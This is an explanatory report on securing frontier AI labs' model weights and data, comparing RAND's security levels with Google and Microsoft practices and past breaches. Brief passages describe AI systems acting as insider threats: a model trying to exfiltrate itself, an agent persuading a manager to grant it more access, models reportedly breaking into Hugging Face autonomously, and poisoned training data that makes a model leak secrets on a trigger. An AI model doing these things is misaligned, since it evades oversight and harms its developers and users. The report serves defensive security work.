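# Can frontier AI labs prevent data breaches with the security practices of large technology firms?

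## What do AI labs need to protect, and from whom?

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy. Labs also hold unpublished research and the private conversations of a very large number of users. All this attracts attackers, from hobbyists to the intelligence services of large states.

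Large technology firms such as Google and Microsoft faced a similar problem earlier, and over about two decades they developed controls to protect their source code (the text of their programs) and their users' data. This report calls those controls "standard practice". People disagree about whether AI labs can rely on them. The answer depends a good deal on which asset is being protected and from which attacker.

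### Four assets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of how to protect them and calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Running it also requires the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but the thief may be able to infer that from the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that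 a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and would not face the legal or commercial pressure that restrains the developer.

The training pipeline is the code, data, software packages and machines used to train a model. Someone who copies it gets the results of a lot of engineering work but no trained model, and some of the training data is hardly secret, since labs often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. An attacker who can change the pipeline gains more, because the change may affect any model later trained with it.

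Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of insights has about the same effect as nearly tripling computing power. Stolen weights give the thief one model immediately, whereas a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains later. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had learned of it before publication could have made each of their own later models more useful. A thief needs computing power, data and engineers to use an insight, but one without them could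 sell it to someone who has them.

User data is the asset most like what large technology firms already guard. It includes what people type and upload, as well as their account details. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Stealing their data would give an attacker material for fraud, blackmail and spying on particular people or companies, roughly what a break-in at an email provider would yield. The theft would harm mainly the users and would not take away the lab's technical lead.

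### Theft, tampering and breach

Theft of a digital asset leaves the original in place, so the lab may not notice it. An attacker who tampers with a model may not need to take anything out of the lab, and the damage comes when the lab and its customers use the altered model. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which describes a system for recording what went into a model, groups tampering by whether it targets the inputs (a compromised starting model, malformed data), the training process (changed settings, injected code) or the finished files. Among other protections, the system records hashes, which are short fingerprints that stop matching if someone changes the file. *AIBoMGen* acknowledges that the system's measures may not be enough against a model that already contains undetectable malicious logic. A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, so a file that was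 already malicious would still pass the check.

RAND's 2024 study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, not tampering. A lab could therefore adopt every measure in it and still train a model on poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to change how the model behaves. An attacker can also combine the two threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe poisoning training data so that the finished model reveals the lab's own insights when triggered.

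A breach is any unauthorised access to an organisation's systems or data, so breaches vary widely in severity. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how its technology was designed, but apparently no training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a handful of outsiders used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, partly through a contractor's access, though using a model is different from having a copy of its weights.

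How bad the labs' record looks therefore depends on which incidents one counts. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they note other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email. RAND had already counted one irreversible leak of a model that was then near the frontier, and possibly a second, citing incidents at Meta and the French lab Mistral. The two counts seem to differ over whether a leak is a theft. Under either definition, there are several known breaches at AI labs but very few or no known thefts of weights. Much of the argument about whether labs can "prevent breaches" is between people who count different things.

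The short list of weight thefts is also weaker evidence about state attackers than it looks, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Routes in

An attack vector is a route an attacker can take, such as a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The attack surface is every point an attacker could target, and it often extends further than an organisation expects. For example, the breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's personal computer.

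That software had a flaw for which a patch (a corrective update) had existed for more than two years. A zero-day, by contrast, is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Attackers reportedly exploited Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, as a zero-day for months before its disclosure in 2014. Many systems remained vulnerable to it long after a patch came out.

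An insider threat comes from someone with legitimate access, such as a disgruntled researcher who copies a project before resigning. Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of the lab, for example by sending a file of model weights from the lab's servers to a machine the attacker controls. This can be trivial for some assets. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it.

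### RAND's scale

Whether a lab can keep attackers out depends on the attackers, whose means vary widely. RAND's study divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should stop attackers in the matching class and those below it.

| Class | Size of one operation | Who this includes | Matching security level |
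|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insider threats |
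| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by such institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

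The budget grows a millionfold from the top row to the bottom. RAND defines each class by the effort behind one operation, so the same state can appear in two rows. The most capable countries can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a few targets. Insiders fit awkwardly because they have little money and no team. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 therefore excludes insiders by design, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

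The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than the others. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. Each level has a benchmark, which is a list of minimum security measures. These measures range from multi-factor login at SL1 to completely isolated networks at SL5.

RAND based all this mainly on expert judgement. Its researchers interviewed 32 people: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (8 of them in security), 6 government national security specialists, 6 prominent figures from the security industry, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs and 2 specialists in insider threats. They also reviewed academic, commercial and government literature, listed 38 attack vectors, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. The experts then debated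 the scores at in-person workshops. The results are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, because many answers were ranges or comments that could not be averaged. RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attackers could realistically use the attack it stops.

The scale is not based on measured break-in rates. RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that security teams should use them to inform their own decisions. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

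The scale has nonetheless spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied its attacker classes to algorithmic insights in July 2026, and a five-level scale also appears in news coverage of the labs, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

It is also dated in one respect, because all five classes consist of people. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, $10,000 will buy a more dangerous operation than it did in 2024. AI systems can also be the attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the German broadcaster DW quoted the company's co-founder as saying that it had all happened "autonomously". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, says a model running inside a lab could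 become an insider threat and try to exfiltrate itself.

### The two positions

The case for copying large technology firms is that their security controls already exist, and companies with enormous numbers of users have run them for years under constant attack. A lab can hire people who have operated these controls and rent much of the rest from a cloud provider. RAND says SL2 consists mainly of security fundamentals and current industry best practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the practices at their lower levels, and that level three is probably within reach of a recognisable company. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, sets out a baseline for member firms, most of which draws "heavily from existing cybersecurity approaches".

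This position also rests on the view that break-ins often succeed because people and processes fail on the defender's side. In the ratings that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected, several attack vectors were feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. A lab that is thorough about such things shuts out many attackers. It does not have to be perfect everywhere, because an intruder who reads the staff forum still cannot easily reach the weights, provided the lab keeps only a few copies and protects them with further defences.

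The opposing case is that a lab has to defend every route of attack, because an attacker needs only one. RAND gives the example of a comprehensively secured system with one extra, less secure copy of the weights, which a thief can take instead. Some of the routes on RAND's list have little to do with software, such as bribery, extortion and job candidates planted by a rival. The list is probably incomplete, since RAND assumes that capable states have methods no outside expert knows about. Organisations that invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have still suffered severe breaches.

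*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, concludes that frontier AI brings threats which older security practices "alone cannot fully address", and that labs face state attackers that no single company can handle. These threats include an AI agent attacking the systems it runs on. Several of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the paper's recommendations. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for it.

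People who favour copying large technology firms' security practices can accept most of this as a description of breaches in general. But they would deny that breaking into the company also gives an attacker access to the model weights, at least when the attacker has less than a state's resources.

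## Which security practices do large technology firms use, and how do they work?

Google has described in some detail how it limits what its own staff can access, in engineering papers and documents for its cloud customers. These describe what Google intends its controls to do, and the company acknowledges that some of its services adopt the latest controls more slowly than others.

An example shows how the controls work together. Suppose an engineer at a company like Google needs to read one customer's record for a support ticket. The engineer later moves to an AI lab that has copied the same controls, and asks to read a file of model weights.

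### Logging in

An engineer logs in by typing a password and then touching a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into the computer. The key is meant to stop phishing, in which an attacker lures an employee to a fake login page and collects whatever the employee types. A one-time code from a text message or an app is a weaker defence because the attacker can pass it to the real site before it expires.

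Lang, Czeskis and colleagues explain in *Security Keys* how the device avoids this. When the engineer first registers it with a website, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, sends the public one to the site and ties the pair to the site's web address. At each later login, the site sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the device along with the page's address. Once the engineer touches the device, it signs the challenge with the private key, and the site checks the signature against its stored public key. On a fake page, the browser passes on the fake address, which doesn't match the registered one, so the device won't sign. An engineer who is fooled by the page can therefore give away only a password.

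Cloudflare, an internet company, faced an attack much like this in July 2022. Within a minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to a copy of the company's login page, on a domain registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Three of them entered their passwords. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that the attacker tried these passwords on the real login page but could not get in. A very similar attack around the same time succeeded against another company, Twilio. Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits, but the security keys' role is fairly clear, since the attacker had correct passwords and still failed. Google reported that none of its more than 85,000 employees had fallen for phishing on a work account since it made keys compulsory in early 2017, according to GigaLaw's *Google Says USB-Based Security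 Keys Keep Employees from Phishing Attacks*, a digest of a 2018 news report. Google could only count phishing that it noticed.

Security keys protect much less against malicious software on the engineer's own computer. Lang and colleagues assume that such software can steal passwords and cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. Requiring the key at the start of every session limits the damage, because the attacker can then act only while the engineer is logged in.

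### Checking the computer

A password and a key identify the engineer, but the engineer's laptop could still be infected or stolen. Companies have traditionally put a firewall around the office network and trusted the machines inside it. *BeyondCorp* (2014), Google's paper on why it was abandoning this approach, points out that an attacker who gets through the firewall can then reach the internal network fairly easily. Google switched to a form of zero trust, in which being on the company's network gives nobody extra access, so an intruder who plugs a laptop into a conference room socket can reach no more than someone connecting from a café.

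A later paper, also titled *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), reports that Google keeps an inventory of its devices, which receives about three million changes a day from more than 15 data sources. A program uses the inventory to assign each device a trust tier. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, there are four tiers, from untrusted to highly privileged. Every application has a minimum tier. When the engineer opens the customer-support tool, a gateway checks the engineer's credentials and the device's tier before it lets the request through. To reach a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and records that agree across all the data sources.

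A laptop can also drop to a middle tier, and lose access to certain applications, if it lacks some minor patches. If it lacks a critical patch, it may be able to reach only the services that fix the problem, and a laptop reported stolen loses all access. These changes usually take effect in less than a second. An attacker who uses the engineer's password on another computer should fail this check, but one who controls the engineer's own fully patched laptop may pass it.

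The check depends on an accurate inventory. Osborn and colleagues describe typing errors that cut employees off from their work, and repairs that left one record containing data from two machines. Google also had to grant exceptions for older services, and gave each an owner and an expiry date so that it would not become permanent.

Fast patching relies partly on this check, because employees who put off an update lose access until they install it. Google's automated systems make sure each server runs current software, including security patches. Patching stops the many attackers who exploit published flaws, but not those who have a zero-day.

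### Opening one record

Even after passing both checks, the engineer cannot open the record. Google's staff have no access to customer data by default, according to the company's 2025 account of privileged access. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which people get only the access that their current task needs. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, argues that a firm should assume any of its accounts could do damage and limit how much, because people make typing errors and fall for phishing, and a few may mean harm.

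The engineer belongs to a group that is eligible for access, but still has to request it and give a real ticket as the reason, which software can check. Google refuses access if the ticket is closed or the employee isn't linked to it. According to Barrett and colleagues, the software can also confirm that the record belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, which would be much harder if employees gave reasons in their own words. Temporary access to a sensitive system typically lasts less than a day, according to Google's 2024 description of how it protects its production services (the live systems that its customers use). Someone who takes over the engineer's account when the engineer has no temporary access gets little from it.

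Even with a grant, the engineer works through what Google calls a safe proxy, a program that offers a fixed set of commands. The engineer can check how much computing power a service is using without approval, but needs approval for risky commands such as accessing or deleting data. The older alternative was a remote shell, which accepts any command. Google has removed shell access for most staff because it is hard to restrict and audit.

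Multi-party authorisation requires a second person to approve a request before it takes effect. This stops an employee from acting alone, and also stops an outsider who has taken over one employee's computer. Two employees who collude can get round it. An outsider who finds a way into one of the company's workstations may also be able to, because the approver probably uses an identical one with the same flaw. For very risky actions, Barrett and colleagues suggest that the requester also confirm the request on a separate, hardened phone. That helps against a widespread compromise of workstations, but used alone it does not stop a dishonest engineer, who can confirm their own request.

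The approval system also has a social weakness, because people find it hard to refuse a request from their manager or from someone standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues recommend letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and say the whole system is "of little value" unless people can say no.

Google makes one exception, for when the access system itself fails and locks everyone out. An engineer can then log in alone with keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and Google records the whole session. Without such an exception, a fault in the access system could leave nobody able to repair it. Google acknowledged in an older white paper that perfect security "does not exist" and that highly privileged employees remain a particular risk.

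### Encryption, logs and outside testers

Large technology firms encrypt stored data, so a thief who takes a disk or copies a file cannot read it without the decryption key. A central key-management system keeps the keys apart from the data, requires permission for each use of a key, and can log each use. Google's cloud customers can also keep their keys with an outside company, in which case Google's staff cannot decrypt the stored data without the customer's approval. Encryption does not protect data from someone the system has already let in, because the system decrypts the data for them.

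Google also logs each access and the reason for it. Its software compares the entries with a list of threat indicators and alerts the security team when something matches. Analysts draw these indicators from past incidents, network traffic and practice attacks. Anomaly detection flags departures from the normal pattern. If engineers on support duty usually open three or four records a day, one who opens three hundred stands out even if each request looked reasonable. The system can revoke access, and a team separate from the engineers investigates.

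Barrett and colleagues explain that Google splits reviews between an engineer's own team and a central team. The engineer's team reviews emergency access, since colleagues know what the job requires and can spot a well-disguised excuse. The central team looks for outside intruders, whose steps across several departments might seem harmless to each department separately. Logs are much less useful when someone has worked in a remote shell, where a knowledgeable insider can easily evade the recording. Google also calls detection "inherently reactive" because it comes after the fact, which was one of its reasons for removing shell access instead of only monitoring it.

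Outside testers check all the other controls. Penetration testers look for flaws in a system, while a red team carries out a full attack as a particular kind of attacker would. For its higher security levels, RAND recommends giving the red team the system's design and code and an employee's login, so that it starts with the access a dishonest engineer would have. The team might try to open the customer's record with a closed ticket, or persuade a busy colleague to approve the request. This testing is useful because it finds controls that attackers can bypass in practice.

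### The same engineer asks for the weights

At the AI lab, the engineer logs in with the same kind of key, on a laptop that must pass the same kind of check. Both controls work the same way whatever the engineer wants to open. The lab can also patch its machines on the same schedule and log the request in the same way.

Tickets are better at limiting access to individual records than to model weights. A support ticket points to one record among millions, and software can check that the record requested matches the ticket. An engineer debugging a model may have a good reason to use the weights, but the work seldom requires only a small part of the file. Temporary access doesn't help much if it lasts long enough to copy the weights.

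At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody, however senior, be allowed to read the weights file directly. Authorised people use the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three kinds. The first offers a few functions that the security team has reviewed. A user can send in text and get text back, or a researcher who is training the model further can exchange certain intermediate results with it without moving the weights. The second lets researchers run any code they like in a secure environment that limits how much data comes out. The third is an isolated room with no network connection, where engineers can work on the weights freely but cannot take electronic devices in or out.

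The reviewed functions work like Google's safe proxy, but they are harder to design. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. An engineer can run it repeatedly until it has returned every weight. A security team reviewing such an interface therefore has to consider what thousands of permitted requests could reveal together, whereas a proxy for customer records can mostly check requests one at a time.

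This adaptation would make researchers' work harder. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) fails SL3 because it gives users full access to the weights. A lab would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into the isolated room. Support staff, by contrast, lose very little when they can see only the record they need.

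Multi-party authorisation carries over with extra conditions. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, including the code of the interface to the weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each complete copy of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) reprints the "dual authorization" rule of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes advice to rotate the approvers to make collusion harder. For model weights, it adds that one of the two approvers must be a designated custodian. The standard describes the rule as particularly important because private companies have limited means of vetting staff against sophisticated adversaries.

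Google's cloud customers can choose to approve or refuse access by Google staff to certain data, except during an outage. This safeguard has no obvious counterpart for model weights, because the lab owns them and anyone who can refuse an employee's request for them normally works for the lab too.

The request may also come from an AI agent. A security key checks that a person is present by requiring a touch, so it doesn't work for requests from software. Google already gives the programs on its servers their own cryptographic identities, and a lab could do the same for its agents and limit each one to the access its task requires. These limits may be hard to maintain. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI systems, describes "privilege creep", in which employees accumulate access as they change roles because nobody cancels their old permissions. An AI system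 could also accumulate access, for instance by persuading a manager that it needs more to finish its work.

### Where the controls fall on RAND's scale

RAND spreads these measures over its first three security levels, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Control | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Password plus a code from a text message or app | Hardware security key for sensitive actions | Also, no permanent access: people must renew permissions |
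| Zero trust, on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's maturity scale | "Traditional" | "Initial" | "Advanced" |
| Access to the weights | Relevant groups of employees | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | At most 100 people with capped output, 50 in an isolated room, 20 able to make copies |
| Second approver | None listed | None listed | Two people for sensitive code; several for each full copy |
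| Encryption | At least 128-bit, best effort | At least 256-bit, with keys in a management system | Dedicated machines for weights and keys |
| Monitoring | Log of who opened the weights and when | Log of all sensitive actions that nobody can edit | Anomaly detection and manual spot checks |
| Patching | Two weeks for company devices, a month in difficult cases | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 days for critical patches on personal devices, 7 on production systems |
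| Testing | Internal review at least once a year | Accredited outside testers; rewards for reported flaws | Well-funded elite red team with code and staff logins |

At SL2, RAND is mainly concerned with gaps in coverage. It wants labs to apply the fundamentals "comprehensively across the board", beginning with the most common routes of attack, such as email and weak passwords. If a lab requires hardware keys on most systems, an attacker can still target the rest. Labs must also keep weights on servers and off laptops, but they may keep extra copies on other servers as long as every copy meets the same rules. An SL2 lab would probably grant access to the weights to an engineer on the development team who asked for it, and would log the access, which is consistent with RAND's decision to leave insiders out of this level.

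At SL3 the lab guards against theft by its own engineers by restricting the interfaces and running an insider-threat programme. It runs background checks on all employees, and every six months it extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. This suggests colleagues can provide useful warnings, though in most cases nobody noticed anything or nobody said so.

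SL3 also requires two independent security layers, meaning that each would hold even if an attacker had completely defeated the other. RAND asks testers to attack each layer separately and to count a failure of either as a failure of the whole system. A system can have many controls and still not meet this requirement. The engineer's request passed through a security key, a device check and a second approver, but malicious software on the engineer's laptop could wait until the engineer had logged in and might then get past the first two together. If the approver's laptop has the same flaw, the third may fail as well. A cap on the data that can leave the weight server is a better candidate for a second layer, provided the lab enforces it on separate machines that the engineer's account cannot change.

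The table also shows that "standard practice" spans more than one security level. Google uses multi-party authorisation for access to customer data and for many of its production services, partly to protect against insiders, yet RAND introduces it only at SL3. A lab's promise to do what large technology firms do is therefore ambiguous, which matters a lot if the thief is an employee. It could mean the fundamentals, which would bring the lab to about SL2, or the stricter controls that Google places around its most sensitive systems, which would take it some way into SL3.

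A lab may also find the stricter version harder to run than Google does. Google says its infrastructure is "fairly homogeneous", which lets it apply controls automatically almost everywhere. Its system for ensuring that only reviewed code runs in production can slow early development, so Google lets some experiments that involve no sensitive data run without it. Many experiments at an AI lab use the model weights, so they would not qualify for this exemption.

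### The published case for carrying the controls over

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), the clearest early statement from a lab, argues that every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models should have "two-party control". Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and anyone who needs access must ask a colleague for time-limited access and give a business reason. Google has essentially the same arrangement for customer data. Anthropic says the pattern is "already in widespread use within major tech companies" and compares it to the two keys that open the most secure vaults and to review rules in food production, medical devices and finance. It says even new labs "without large enterprise resources" can adopt it.

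For software development, Anthropic recommends two existing frameworks, one from NIST and one for tracing where software came from, because it says producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. That is plausible for the code around a model, but less obviously true of the weights, which nobody writes and a reviewer cannot read line by line.

Anthropic presented the controls of large firms as a starting point that labs could adopt quickly, and did not claim they would be enough. In the same post, it wrote that labs must secure frontier models to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies", and that it would have to go beyond its own recommendations as models improved. The post gives no evidence about how often two-party control has prevented a theft, so the case for that control rests on the analogy and on its use by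 large firms.

RAND's study supports part of this. It recommends that organisations at about SL1 or SL2 rely on established products, because a small team that builds its own security tools is more likely to create new flaws than to fix old ones. From SL3 upwards, it describes custom work as worthwhile in addition to those products.

Labs have since adopted at least some of these measures. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, include two-party authorisation, controls on which software can run on employees' computers, rules for managing changes and limits on outgoing data. The first three resemble practices at large technology firms, while the limits on outgoing data are closer to RAND's measures for weights. Commitments to protect weights have also become common. Eleven of the twelve companies with published frontier safety policies include the security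 of model weights in them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The exception is the South Korean company Naver.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a fuller list in its analysis of a model of a lab, without naming a real one. The modelled lab has hardware keys, device checks, short sessions for privileged accounts, multi-party approval for access to the most sensitive assets, separated networks, and central monitoring with anomaly detection. A Google engineer would recognise nearly all of these practices. The paper specifies that the design should resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not states or sophisticated insiders. The lab's coding agents can access some of its internal systems, and its deployed model's access can grow over time.

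Outsiders can do little to check how thoroughly a lab applies such controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report roughly how many employees and contractors can use a model, how many can train it further and how many can access its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Readers could compare these figures with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people, but could not use them to judge the quality of the interfaces.

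## How well have these practices protected the large firms themselves?

Google and Microsoft have both suffered serious breaches, and Google adopted several of the controls described above after one of these breaches. How much a breach counts against standard practice depends on the state of the control that should have stopped it. A control is absent if the company did not have it, partly applied if the company used it in some places but not where the attack happened, and defeated if the company used it there and the attacker got past it. Absent and partly applied controls are a reason to apply standard practice more thoroughly, whereas a defeated control suggests that standard practice may not be enough. A single breach often involves several controls in different states.

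### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an attack on its corporate network from China, part of a campaign now known as Operation Aurora. A month later, Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attackers had stolen intellectual property and had targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google believed a main goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date of creation, but not the text of any email. Google also found that outsiders had routinely been reading the accounts of dozens of other advocates for human rights in China, which it attributed to phishing or malicious software on the users' own computers.

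The attackers seem to have got in by tricking particular employees. Within hours of the announcement, *Google's response to being attacked by China* (Esler, 2010) attributed the attack to targeted phishing. Two days later, Microsoft confirmed that the campaign had used a flaw in its Internet Explorer browser that it had not yet patched. Google did not reveal when the attackers first got in, so it is unclear how long they had been there.

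The attackers also looked for ways to log in as other people. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which cites information from Google, they tried to find the source code for account logins, the engineers who worked on it, and where companies keep the cryptographic keys behind login cookies. The Board was a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Someone who holds such a key may be able to make their own login cookies and log in without a password.

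Patching could not have kept the attackers out, because they had a zero-day. Google also largely lacked the controls that might have contained them once they were inside, since it had not yet adopted zero trust or hardware security keys.

Google introduced both afterwards, and it also changed how its services recognise logged-in users. After a login, a service gives the user's browser a token, a piece of data that stands in for the password. In the simplest design, the service accepts any token with a valid signature, so a thief who has the signing key can forge as many tokens as they like. Google switched as far as possible to "stateful" tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them. The service would reject a forged token, even one with a valid signature, because it would not be in the database. Google still uses some of the simpler tokens but has shortened how long they stay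 valid. It also replaces its signing keys automatically where it can, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

The Board found that other cloud providers had also responded to Aurora, in different ways. Amazon's system, for example, signs each request with a signature that authorises only that action, so an attacker who intercepts it cannot use it for anything else.

The Board's account of Google's changes comes from Google, which competes with Microsoft for cloud customers. The Board's review gives no example of a failed attempt to forge Google's new tokens, so there is little direct evidence that the rebuilt system has stopped an attack. There is some indirect evidence, because what appears to be the same group later forged tokens at Microsoft, which had not made equivalent changes.

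### Microsoft's three breaches

In March 2022 Lapsus$, a loose extortion group whose members included teenagers, published parts of the source code for Microsoft's Bing search engine and Cortana assistant. Microsoft said the group had taken over a single account with limited access. Its staff were already investigating that account when the group publicly boasted about the intrusion, and they interrupted the theft partway through.

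Microsoft did not explain how the group had taken over the account, but it described the group's usual methods, which included buying stolen passwords, paying employees for access and sending someone login prompts until they approved one. Hardware keys would stop most of these, though not a bribed employee. Microsoft already used multi-factor login widely, so it had probably applied the control only partly, but this is a guess. Microsoft also said that the leak did not increase the risk to its customers, because the company does not rely on keeping its code secret for security. An AI lab could not say the same about model weights, because their theft is itself the harm.

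The second breach was much more serious. From May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The theft took place shortly before the secretary of state visited Beijing.

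The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but had not. The key should only have worked for consumer email, but Microsoft had combined its lists of consumer and business signing keys at customers' request without properly updating the software that checks tokens. As a result, business email had begun to accept tokens signed with either kind of key. The Board concluded that the stolen key gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world. Giving every State Department employee a hardware security key would not have stopped this, because a forged token skips the login.

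An old key was still valid because Microsoft had automated key replacement on its business system but not on its consumer system, where staff replaced keys by hand. After this manual process caused a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys entirely. It had no alert for aging keys. Microsoft had therefore applied key rotation only partly, and it lacked other controls altogether. Google uses a database to check whether it issued a token, but Microsoft had no such check, and one key covered all consumer accounts.

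The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the breach in mid-June 2023, when a rule the team had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. Few if any of the other victims had that licence, and the Board heard that few organisations examined the log in detail. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens. By the time it cancelled the key, the group had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The intrusion may have begun before mid-May, because Microsoft kept the logs used to date it for only 30 days.

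Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said in a blog post that the most likely source was a crash dump, a file that a system saves when it fails, which the group could have reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft had not found a crash dump with the key in it, and it realised soon after publishing that the post was inaccurate. It corrected the post in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Other companies' accounts of their own breaches may contain similar errors that nobody has had the authority to check.

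The engineer's account did lead to a real intrusion. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave an Affirmed engineer a login to the corporate network. According to Microsoft, Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. Between April and August 2021, the group used the device to capture a login token and enter the network as the engineer, and Microsoft believes the group saw sensitive information about authentication. Microsoft suspects that the key theft is connected to this intrusion but has no direct evidence. A thorough device check should have caught the problem before Microsoft let the device connect, so Microsoft had only partly applied this control too.

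The Board called the 2023 breach "preventable" and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It listed eight technical measures, including automatic key rotation and stateful tokens, and found that at least one major cloud provider already used each of them. Any of the eight would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the breach. This is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, but it mainly concerns what the group did with the stolen key. Nobody knows how the group stole it, so it is unclear whether better practice would have prevented the theft. Monthly key rotation would still have made a large difference, because the group would have had to steal a recent key and then another one every month.

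The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA considered the campaign consistent with a highly sophisticated state attacker, but it depended on gaps that other companies had closed with ordinary engineering. Almost immediately after Microsoft cancelled the key, the group began phishing for access to the same mailboxes.

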